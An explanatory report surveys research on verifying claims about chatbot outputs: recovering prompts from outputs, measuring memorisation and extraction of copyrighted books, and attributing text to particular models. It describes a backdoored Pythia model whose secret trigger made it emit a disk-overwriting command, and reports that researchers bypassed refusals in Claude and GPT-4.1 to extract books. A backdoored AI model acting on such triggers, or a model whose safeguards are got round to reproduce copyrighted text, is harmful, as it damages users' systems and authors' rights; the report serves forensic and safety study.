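Skapars and colleagues tested how far a prompt found by SODA can be trusted by counting the reported matches that were not the real prompt. When SODA had only the output text, 98.2% of its matches were wrong for one-token outputs, 78.6% for five tokens, 15% for 25 and none for 50. "Your face is ugly" is about four tokens long, so most of the matches for User 58's complaint would probably be wrong. None of the matches were wrong when SODA had the top two logits for each output token, or only the top logit for each token if the output was at least two tokens long.

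These figures are false discovery rates, the share of wrong answers among the reported matches. They don't measure the false positive rate, or how often the test accepts a forged output, because every output in the experiment came from a real prompt. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing a forgery, Skapars and colleagues had SODA search for a prompt of the wrong length, for example three tokens when the real prompt had five. SODA reported no match for any mismatched pair of lengths from one to five tokens.

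They conclude from this that if a developer uses SODA and finds a prompt that matches the logits, the answer is very likely genuine and that prompt is very likely the one the user typed. If the search fails, the developer can use SODA's past success rate. SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so they argue that a failed search at that length gives 90% confidence that the prompt, if there was one, was not four tokens long.

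That confidence depends on what the developer believed beforehand. If they thought a four-token prompt was 50% likely, a failed search lowers that probability to 9%. If they thought it was 95% likely, the probability falls only to 66%. The developer would also have to repeat the search for every plausible length, and SODA recovered almost no ten-token prompts from any model bigger than TinyStories-33M.

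The greater obstacle is the missing logits. A screenshot of a chat window contains none, and the developer can't compute them afterwards without the prompt. Some companies' APIs can return the probabilities of the top few tokens, which a user could save and publish with the complaint. A developer who had recorded the logits would probably have recorded the prompt too, and could re-run it. Without logits, SODA also assumes greedy decoding, which Skapars and colleagues say is uncommon in deployed systems.

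SODA may be more useful for a developer who suspects that somebody has tampered with the model. Skapars and colleagues ran it on a version of Pythia-1.4B that other researchers had trained to misbehave when given secret trigger phrases. Given the logits, SODA recovered six of the triggers exactly, each within 1,000 steps. One was "older filter then brands external", which made the model output a command that overwrites a disk. A developer is unlikely to guess such a prompt, so a complaint about the command could be true even if the developer could not reproduce it.

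### Models trained to guess the prompt

One can train a second model to predict prompts, which avoids running a new search for every output. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to do this from a language model's next-token probabilities. Its inverter, trained on 2.3 million instructions, recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly for Llama 2 7B and 23% for its chat version. A variant given only a sampled answer from the chat version recovered none exactly.

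Users can sometimes recover a model's probabilities even when they are hidden, because some programming interfaces let users add a bonus to the score of any token. Morris and colleagues look for the smallest bonus that makes a token the model's top choice, which gives the gap between that token's original score and the highest score. Repeating this for every token gives all the probabilities.

Nazir and colleagues used the link between probabilities and hidden states to shrink each list of probabilities to the length of the hidden state. Their inverter could then use the probabilities from up to 64 output tokens instead of one, which helps because some parts of a prompt don't affect the answer until later. It exactly recovered 51% of prompts to the Llama 2 chatbot and 60% of a separate set of coding prompts, on which the best earlier method recovered 17%. On the newer Llama 3 chatbot, its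 best result was 33%.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, need only the text of one answer. They sample many texts from the target model, reverse the order of the tokens and train a new model to continue the reversed texts. They then briefly train it on real prompts with the target's answers, also reversed. Given an answer, the new model writes the prompt from its last token to its first. They report an exact match of 64.8% for a small Qwen chatbot and 17% for the Llama 2 chatbot. These figures are probably shares of matching tokens, not of whole prompts, because the average token overlap is lower than the exact match for both chatbots. If the exact match counted whole prompts, the average overlap would be at least as high, since every prompt recovered whole has an overlap of 100%.

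Inverters do better on natural prompts than on random ones because they learn what people tend to ask. For the same reason, they will produce a plausible prompt for a forged answer as readily as for a genuine one. Suhail and colleagues look for a prompt that leads to a similar answer, not necessarily the original prompt. The developer of TriviaLLM could use an inverter to suggest natural prompts and then run each one many times. If the chatbot regularly produces insults, it has a fault whether or not User 58 is telling the truth.

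## How probable a text is under a model

A tester who has a model's weights can directly compute the probability that a prompt leads to a particular text, which is faster than running the prompt many times and counting. If the prompt is one that people really type, this probability shows how likely the model is to produce the text in ordinary use. A probability far higher than that of comparable text the model was not trained on is also evidence that the model was trained on the text.

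### Computing the probability in one run

Researchers usually split a passage *z* into a prefix of *a* tokens, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix of *j* tokens. The extraction probability *p*<sub>z</sub> is the likelihood of exactly that suffix after the prefix, under a stated decoding scheme:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} P(z_t \mid z_1 \dots z_{t-1}).$$

The common choice is 50 tokens (about 38 words) for each half, and top-k sampling with *k* = 40 and a temperature of 1.

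When a transformer reads a text, it computes logits for the next token at every position, and the logits at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The tester can therefore get all the factors of the product at once:

1. Feed the whole passage, prefix and suffix, into the model.
2. At each position, starting with the last token of the prefix, apply the decoding scheme to the logits. For top-k sampling, this means discarding all but the 40 highest and turning those into probabilities.
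3. Look up the probability of the token that really comes next in the passage.
4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities and convert the sum back. (Multiplying many small numbers directly would cause rounding errors.)

Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the tester supplies the passage's next token at every step, even if the model would have generated a different one. Suppose the passage is "the orange cat" and the prefix is "the". If the model gives "orange" a probability of 0.02 after "the", and "cat" a probability of 0.3 after "the orange", then *p*<sub>z</sub> is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006.

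If each token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token suffix has a *p*<sub>z</sub> of about 0.5%, and a 100-token suffix about 0.003%. A threshold of 0.1% is very demanding for a 50-token suffix, because the tokens need an average probability of about 87% (the geometric mean, 0.001^(1/50)) to reach it. At most three of the 50 tokens can have a probability as low as 10%, even if all the others have a probability of 100%.

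Earlier studies mostly used greedy decoding and checked whether the one resulting text matched. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can miss a memorised passage. For one training passage, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix and second for the 37th. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. Top-k sampling sometimes picks the second-ranked token, after which the rest of the passage is likely, so *p*<sub>z</sub>, the probability of generating the whole suffix in one attempt, was 16.2%. On 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which were in the training data, greedy decoding with the smaller Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3%, while top-k sampling could eventually reproduce 9%.

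### How many attempts it takes

Hayes and colleagues turn *p*<sub>z</sub> into a number of attempts. By the formula for repeated independent attempts, a user who wants to see the suffix at least once with probability *p* needs a number of attempts *n* such that

$$1 - (1-p_z)^n \ge p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (1-p_z)^n \le 1-p.$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*<sub>z</sub>) ≤ log(1 − *p*). Since log(1 − *p*<sub>z</sub>) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

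$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

If *p*<sub>z</sub> is 0.1%, it takes 693 attempts to have an even chance of generating the text. The average number of attempts needed is higher, at 1,000, because it occasionally takes far more. In the Pythia example, where *p*<sub>z</sub> is 16.2%, four attempts give an even chance and 17 give a 95% chance. Hayes and colleagues checked the rule on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the frequencies matched the computed probabilities.

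The rule assumes that every attempt uses the same prefix and decoding scheme, and another scheme may need far fewer attempts. It also assumes that the user has already typed the prefix. If a million people typed a prefix with a *p*<sub>z</sub> of 0.1%, about 1,000 would get the exact suffix. But few people type 50 tokens of a novel into a chatbot, so a high *p*<sub>z</sub> after such a prefix is on its own weak support for the ordinary-use claim.

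### 200 books and 14 models

The largest application of this measure is to books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that was in the training data of Meta's Llama models. They chose half at random and the other half by hand, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample doesn't represent Books3 as a whole.

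For each book, they computed *p*<sub>z</sub> for 100-token windows starting every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby* alone. The overlap matters because a passage can be easier to extract from one starting point than from another, and nobody outside the company knows where the training process split the book. They then computed the coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix with a *p*<sub>z</sub> above a threshold.

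Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, coverage at the 0.1% threshold was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but it was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares that book with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* at three higher thresholds.

| Model | Book | *p*<sub>z</sub> at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
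|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on both books. An average over many books would have hidden the contrast, because only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages passed the 0.1% threshold on Llama 3.1 70B. Models of similar size also differ on the same book, with coverage of *The Alchemist* at 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

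High coverage means that the model can continue many short passages, each from its own genuine prefix, but not necessarily that anyone can get the whole book in one go. To get their near-exact copy of *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues used beam search, a deterministic decoding scheme that keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of just one. Their program gave the model only the opening words and the chapter headings, and the result scored 0.992 for word-by-word similarity with the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

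### Controls against false positives

To check that a *p*<sub>z</sub> of 0.1% indicates memorisation, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure in cases where the model could not have memorised the book.

Cooper and colleagues' first control was Microsoft's Phi 4, a model whose developers had deliberately left whole copyrighted books out of its training data. It still passed the threshold on a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Apart from the copyright notice and a list of page numbers, these were quotations from other sources, including the King James Bible, Malcolm X and Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. The researchers found that every passage Phi 4 could reproduce also appeared in several places online, so the test had presumably detected real memorisation, but of copies outside the book.

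The second control consisted of four books published in 2025, after all 14 models had been released. Again, the only passages above the threshold were copyright notices and older quotations. One of the books, *Careless People*, opens with a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, to which Llama 3.1 70B gave a *p*<sub>z</sub> of 2.8%. None of the new text in these books reached a probability of one in ten billion under any model with 50-token prefixes.

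A longer prefix gives the model more context, so Cooper and colleagues also tried prefixes of up to 800 tokens. Apart from the copyright notice, Llama 3.1 70B gave only one of about 62,000 suffixes from *Great Big Beautiful Life*, one of the 2025 novels, a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁶, which is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

The gap means that the 0.1% threshold misses a lot of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues instead set a threshold for each of four Books3 titles, equal to the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of a later book by the same author. They first removed the later books' quotations from older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the later book paired with *The Hunger Games*. The thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model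 had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only one window of *Killer Instinct* passed.

Each of these thresholds is the maximum from one control book, so it has no certified false positive rate, and a different control book might have given a higher threshold. The passages closest to the threshold are the least certain. When Cooper and colleagues required a probability 100,000 times the threshold, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* fell to 55.6%.

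A model can have memorised a passage that it will practically never output. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user would very probably get only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim. For the rest of the 68.5%, the probability is evidence that the model trained on the text, but it hardly matters in ordinary use. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if its probability clears the threshold from the controls and someone can obtain it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts.

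### From reproduction to memorisation

Plaintiffs and researchers often go straight from "the model reproduced this text" to "the model memorised it". Cooper and colleagues set out the steps in between. With the assumptions spelled out, the argument runs:

1. After a stated prompt and under a stated decoding scheme, the model gives the passage the probability *p*<sub>z</sub>.
2. Under the same procedure, comparable passages from outside the training data almost never get so high a probability.
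3. So neither the prompt nor a general skill at predicting text explains the score, and the model has information about this passage in particular.
4. That information comes from the prompt or the weights. The prompt can't account for it, so it is in the weights.
5. Weights acquire information about a particular passage only through training. So the passage, or a near-copy of it, was in the training data, and the model has memorised it.

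The probability and the control scores are measurements, but the conclusion that the model has specific information about the text is an inference that depends on how comparable the controls are. A perfect match may not exist. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write a new Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester would have to use other recent mysteries and say so. If the chatbot can search the web, the weights aren't the only possible source of the information. The conclusion also covers a passage, not a whole book, and doesn't identify the copy from which the model learned it. *Careless People* quotes a line from *The Great Gatsby*, for example, so someone who knew the line only from *Careless People* could wrongly conclude that the model had trained on that book.

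Failing to extract a text doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* on Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so a tester who stopped at 50 tokens would have missed most of what the model had memorised.

A capable model can complete short or formulaic text it has never seen, as the Wikipedia experiment with ten-token suffixes showed. In that experiment, Cooper and colleagues used the controls to set thresholds. A ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, whereas a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. Under greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced only one of the 5,000 control passages with 50-token suffixes, and that passage turned out to be in the training data. Sets of supposedly unseen texts can easily include training texts copied under another title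 or on another website, which weakens the case of researchers who conclude from such completions that extraction is unreliable evidence.

The prompt may also supply the content. The economist Tyler Cowen compares prompting to staring at a toothpick, where a precise enough gaze can find any message, including today's newspaper. The 800-token prefixes are a good answer to this objection for ordinary prefixes, since even that much of a new novel didn't lead the model to its next lines. They don't answer it for prompts optimised by a search algorithm. Schwarzschild and colleagues had counted a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text produced it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. They then did the same with a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson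 made at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that. If the tester runs the same search on the controls, their scores rise too, and so does the threshold.

The GPT-2 demonstration fails the same comparison. The experimenters chose the model's input vectors themselves, and the method worked as well for random words as for news sentences.

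### Near-copies that exact matching misses

*p*<sub>z</sub> measures only the probability of the exact suffix. A model that has learned a novel from several editions may spread its probability over versions that differ in a comma or a spelling, so each version has a low probability. If the suffix in the tester's edition contains a token outside the model's top 40, *p*<sub>z</sub> is zero, even if the model gets every other word right.

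Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured the total probability of all suffixes within an edit distance of five from the original 50 tokens, meaning that at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements turn one into the other. There are too many such suffixes to compute the probability of each, since with a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion differ from the original by at most two replaced tokens. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because a reliable estimate for a passage near the 0.1% threshold requires about 100,000 samples.

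Their method is a modified beam search that follows only tokens that top-k sampling could choose:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial texts and extend each of them in the same way.
3. At the last token, keep all the candidates, up to 800.
4. Discard those more than five edits from the original and add up the exact probabilities of the rest.

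The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some near-copies. The bound is usually useful for memorised passages, because a text with a high total probability has to stay near the top of the model's ranking at almost every step, and beam search follows the top-ranked continuations. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

Llama 1 13B gave the exact text of one *Gatsby* passage a probability of 14%, but the exact text and its near-copies together had a probability of at least 72%. For Llama 2 70B, exact matching missed 1,606 *Gatsby* passages that passed the 0.1% threshold when near-copies were counted. In 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero. Many of the differences between the near-copies and the exact text were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Exact matching missed only 76 passages for Llama 2 7B, so it undercounts more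 for larger models.

On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the share that counted as extracted depended on the method:

| | Exact text only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k sampling, probability at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

A looser match could also produce more false positives, but the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 passages from after the training cutoff.

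### What production chatbots reproduced

Companies that sell access to a chatbot rarely let outsiders compute the probability of a text. They also filter the output and train their models to refuse some requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore measured how much of a book they could extract. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright. The only text from each book that they gave the chatbots was a short opening snippet. They then counted the share of the book's words that the replies reproduced in the right order, in near-exact blocks of at least 100 words.

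The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Chatbot | Refused at first | Share of the book | Longest block | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues had to bypass the safeguards that caused the refusals to get these results from Claude and GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other experiments produced 10% of the book or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4% doesn't show how much the model had memorised.

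The table doesn't rank the chatbots by risk. Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each chatbot, in part to avoid output filters, and mostly reported the run that produced the most text. All four date from 2025, and the companies have since released newer models.

The argument for memorisation here depends on the length of the matches. Nobody reproduces thousands of words of someone else's novel by coincidence, and even ten-token matches, which are much weaker evidence, are uncommon for unseen text. The one control book was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained. As expected, none of the chatbots completed its opening snippet, which was the first step, so the experiment did not test whether the 100-word criterion gives false positives on unseen text.

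When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the book's characters and plot, but no block of 100 words matched the book. Ahmed and colleagues therefore don't count this as extraction, although a reader might well take it for a copy.

These results are good evidence for the training claim and the possibility claim. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because few users would send hundreds of requests to get a chatbot to recite a novel. But the opening request to Gemini and Grok was plain, so an ordinary user could probably get at least some of the text from them.

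### Scores that depend on the settings

All of these figures depend on how much text the model gets as a prompt, how the program picks tokens and what counts as a match:

| Study | Prefix | Decoding scheme | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | 50 tokens | Greedy; top-k with k = 40 | The exact next 50 tokens, within a chosen number of attempts |
| Cooper and colleagues, 200 books | 50 tokens; 25 to 800 for a few books | Top-k with k = 40 | The exact next 50 tokens, with a probability of at least 0.1% |
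| Cooper and colleagues, matched controls | 50 tokens | Greedy; top-k with k = 40 | The exact next 10 or 50 tokens, with a score above the controls' threshold |
| Cooper and colleagues, near-copies | 50 tokens | Greedy; top-k with k = 40 | The next 50 tokens with up to five edits |
| Ahmed and colleagues | The book's opening sentence or two | Temperature 0, with other settings that differ by chatbot | Near-exact blocks of at least 100 words |

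Changing the decoding scheme can reverse a comparison between models. Hayes and colleagues compared Pythia 1B with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection. Pythia reproduced more of the Enron emails under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo reproduced more under top-k sampling at every number of attempts.

Thresholds don't carry over between settings either. The one passage of *Great Big Beautiful Life* that reached 10⁻¹⁶ would have counted as memorised under any of the thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, although Llama 3.1 70B cannot have trained on that novel. Those thresholds were set using 50-token prefixes and other books, while the passage reached 10⁻¹⁶ only with a prefix of at least 200 tokens. A tester who changes the prefix, the decoding scheme or the kind of text has to run the controls again.

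## Whether a text came from this model or another writer

A model can assign high probability to a text it did not write. Llama 3.1 70B assigns many passages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* a far higher probability than almost anything it would write, even though J. K. Rowling wrote them. A high likelihood is therefore poor evidence for the occurrence claim. The tester needs to know whether the text resembles the model's usual output, which is not its most probable output.

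### Typical text and probable text

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with 90 heads is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so the coin gives exactly 90 heads 13% of the time. Someone who sees 100 heads should therefore suspect a different coin, even though that is the most probable sequence for this one.

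The same reasoning works for text if one measures surprise. The surprise of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.11 for heads and 2.30 for tails. The average surprise of the coin's tosses, called its entropy, is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33. In a run of 100 tosses, the average surprise is 0.33 if there are 90 heads, 0.11 if all are heads, and 1.20 if there are 50 heads, as in a run from a fair coin. A run is typical of the coin if its average surprise is close to 0.33.

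A language model's entropy changes from token to token, because the model is sometimes nearly certain of the next word and sometimes not. For a text *y* of *N* tokens after a prompt *x*, let *p*ₙ(*v*) be the probability that the model gives token *v* at position *n*. The text's average surprise *S* and the model's average entropy *H* along the text are

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n(y_n), \qquad H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{v} p_n(v)\log p_n(v).$$

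If the model sampled the text, *S* − *H* should be close to zero. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses this as a test, attributing the text to the model if |*S* − *H*| is at most some tolerance *t*.

In one of their examples, a model continues "The sun". It gives "also" a probability of 0.20 and then, because of Hemingway's novel, gives "rises" 0.88. The surprises are 1.61 and 0.13, which average 0.87. The model's entropies at the two positions are 1.45 and 0.53, which average 0.99. The gap, average surprise minus average entropy, is −0.12, so "also rises" is about as surprising as the model's own choices usually are. The model gives "burns" a probability of only 0.02 after "also", so "also burns" has an average surprise of 2.76 and a gap of 1.77.

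Most human text has a positive gap, because people choose words with low probability under the model more often than the model does. Memorised text has a much higher log-likelihood than the model's ordinary output, but the test can still mistake it for the model's own writing. If a model gives each token of a songwriter's lyric a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest among 100 other tokens, *S* is 0.01 and *H* is 0.10. The gap is only −0.09, so the test attributes the lyric to the model. Such low entropy suggests memorisation, because a model's predictions are rarely that certain for every word when it writes something new.

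*Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (Sun and Cai, 2026) also compares each token's log-probability with the value expected under the model and divides the difference by its standard deviation. It uses the same token probabilities to fit one regression for detecting training data and another for detecting AI-written text. Whether a score is evidence that a text was in the training data or that AI wrote it depends on the labelled examples used to fit the regression.

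### Testing for one named model

The earliest detectors simply flagged texts with a high likelihood. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, looks at the likelihood of similar texts as well. As *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains, it makes *k* slightly reworded copies of a text *y* and computes how far the original stands out:

$$d(y) = \frac{\log p(y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(\tilde y_i)}{\tilde\sigma},$$

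where *ỹ*ᵢ is a reworded copy and *σ̃* is the standard deviation of the copies' log-likelihoods. Rewording a model's own text tends to make it less probable, whereas rewording human text can change the probability in either direction. The method is slow because the model has to score every copy.

Radvand and colleagues compared such detectors with their own on three models. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of 500 human texts from each of three collections and had it write 300-token versions. The table gives the share of the model's texts that each test caught while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the human ones.

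| Model | News: likelihood alone | News: *S* − *H* | Wikipedia: likelihood alone | Wikipedia: *S* − *H* | Stories: likelihood alone | Stories: *S* − *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89% | 97% | 1% | 96% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 2% | 100% | 5% | 92% | 46% | 99% |
| Qwen 32B | 99% | 100% | 1% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Likelihood alone fails on Wikipedia because factual human prose is also predictable. Subtracting the entropy corrects for most of this predictability. DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 over the nine combinations, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for *S* − *H*. But people wrote all the comparison texts, so the 1% figure doesn't cover text from a sister model.

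Radvand and colleagues also prove limits on the error rates for texts of any finite length. For a vocabulary of *K* tokens and a small tolerance *t*, the chance that the test misses a text the model did write is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-N\left(\frac{t}{c\,\log K}\right)^{2}\right), \qquad c = \frac{4\sqrt 2}{\log 2} \approx 8.2.$$

The bound shrinks exponentially with length, but very slowly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a tolerance of 0.5, it is 1.98 for a 300-token text, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. It falls to 5% only at about 106,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The corresponding bound on false positives also assumes that the real writer's text differs from the model's by some minimum amount, which nobody can check for an unknown writer. The experiments are better evidence for ordinary lengths. In most of them, the detection rate was within two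 percentage points of its 150-token value after 30 to 150 tokens, and Wikipedia text needed the most tokens.

If a company shows only its model's answers, the tester can estimate the probabilities by asking for many continuations at every position. About 1,000 per position were usually enough, or 300,000 requests for a 300-token text.

### When the prompt is missing

In these experiments the tester knew the 30 tokens that came before the text, but someone who finds a text online usually doesn't know what preceded it. If a user asks a chatbot for a limerick about a tax inspector called Norbert, the name "Norbert" is almost certain to appear. Without the request, "Norbert" is one of thousands of possible names, and the chatbot's own limerick looks improbable enough to seem human-written. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) found that access to the true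 prompt raised the AUROC of every detector of this kind it tested by at least 0.1.

Finding a prompt that makes a text probable doesn't show that the model wrote it, because an unrestricted search will often find such a prompt for a human text too. A missing prompt should matter less when comparing the text's probability under several models, because it lowers the probability under all of them.

### Choosing among candidate models

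The simplest comparison computes *S* for the text under each candidate and picks the model with the lowest value. If model *B* wrote the text, model *A*'s average surprise exceeds *B*'s, in expectation, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_n^B(v)\log\frac{p_n^B(v)}{p_n^A(v)},$$

which is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. Radvand and colleagues tried this on 300-token texts from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Qwen 32B. No model was wrongly blamed for more than 2% of the others' texts. The comparison missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts, but at most 4% for any other model. The trouble was presumably its relative, Llama 2.

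For the simple case where both models draw every token independently from a fixed distribution, they also prove that the two error rates of any test add up to at least ½*e*^(−*ND*), where *N* is the number of tokens and *D* is the difference between the models per token. For a 300-token text, this minimum is 2.5% if two sister models differ by 0.01 per token and 37% if they differ by 0.001.

Comparing likelihoods directly requires token probabilities from every candidate model, which companies often withhold. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with ATLAS, which makes a small adaptation of one open model for each suspected family, trained on about 30,000 of that family's texts. It then compares how probable the text is under each adapted copy, without using the prompt and with a limit on how much any single token can count. With five families (GPT,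 Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama), it was right 99.7% of the time when the training data included both the kind of text and the model version. Accuracy was 98% on new kinds of text, 84% on new versions and 74% when both were new, so anyone relying on such a tool has to keep retraining it as new versions appear.

The newest models can do something similar just by reading. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only one of 9,687 human documents as AI prose and detected 97% of the fully AI-written ones. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight companies. The models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude,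 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A verdict of "Claude" is therefore weaker evidence that Claude wrote the text if Kimi could plausibly have written it.

### How sampling settings change the result

A model's typical text depends on its decoding scheme. At a temperature of 0.5, the coin's 90% chance of heads becomes 98.8%, so a typical run of 100 flips has about 99 heads. The run's average surprise under the original probabilities is about 0.13, well below the original coin's entropy of 0.33. A tester who doesn't know about the temperature would conclude that a different coin produced the run.

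In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had Llama 3.2 3B answer 2,000 prompts under each of 37 sampling settings. They tested two detectors that, like Radvand's, compare a text's surprise with an expected value. Binoculars computes the expected value using a second, closely related model, and Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker successor to DetectGPT. The table gives both detectors' AUROCs for separating the model's texts from human ones.

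| Setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Top-k with k = 50 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Top-k with k = 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. Like a high temperature, it pushes the model towards odd words, and Binoculars then rates the machine text as more human than the human text. Binoculars' AUROC of 0.02 means its scores still separate the two groups, but in the wrong order, so a second threshold for suspiciously high scores would detect the machine text. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.44 means its scores hardly separate them.

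The common assumption that human text is less probable than machine text also fails here. The average perplexity, which is *e* to the power of *S*, was 14 for the human texts, 4 for the model's texts at temperature 0.7, and 38 at temperature 1. (A few very strange texts may have inflated the last figure.)

A developer who knows its own settings can compute *S* and *H* from the adjusted probabilities, but an outsider has to guess the settings. Dubois and colleagues tried averaging over all 37 settings, which helped slightly in most cases, but the test still did poorly with high temperatures or repetition penalties. A classifier trained on texts from all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each setting. Its accuracy fell to 72% on average when they replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source.

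### Short, edited and constrained texts

User 58's insult, "Your face is ugly", is shorter than any text in the experiments of Radvand or Dubois. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested how well classifiers could identify which model wrote a short or altered text. The classifiers used vocabulary, formatting, grammar and meaning to choose among eight models from different families, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy was 81% on unedited answers and 72% after another language model had paraphrased them. It fell to 56% when the researchers also cropped the paraphrased answers and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. With only 50 words of that stripped text, it was between 22% and 27%.

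The task affects how easily a text's source can be identified as much as the editing does. When Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on, it identified the source of 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewritten texts. A model rewriting someone's paragraph makes few choices of its own, so the result contains little that identifies the model.

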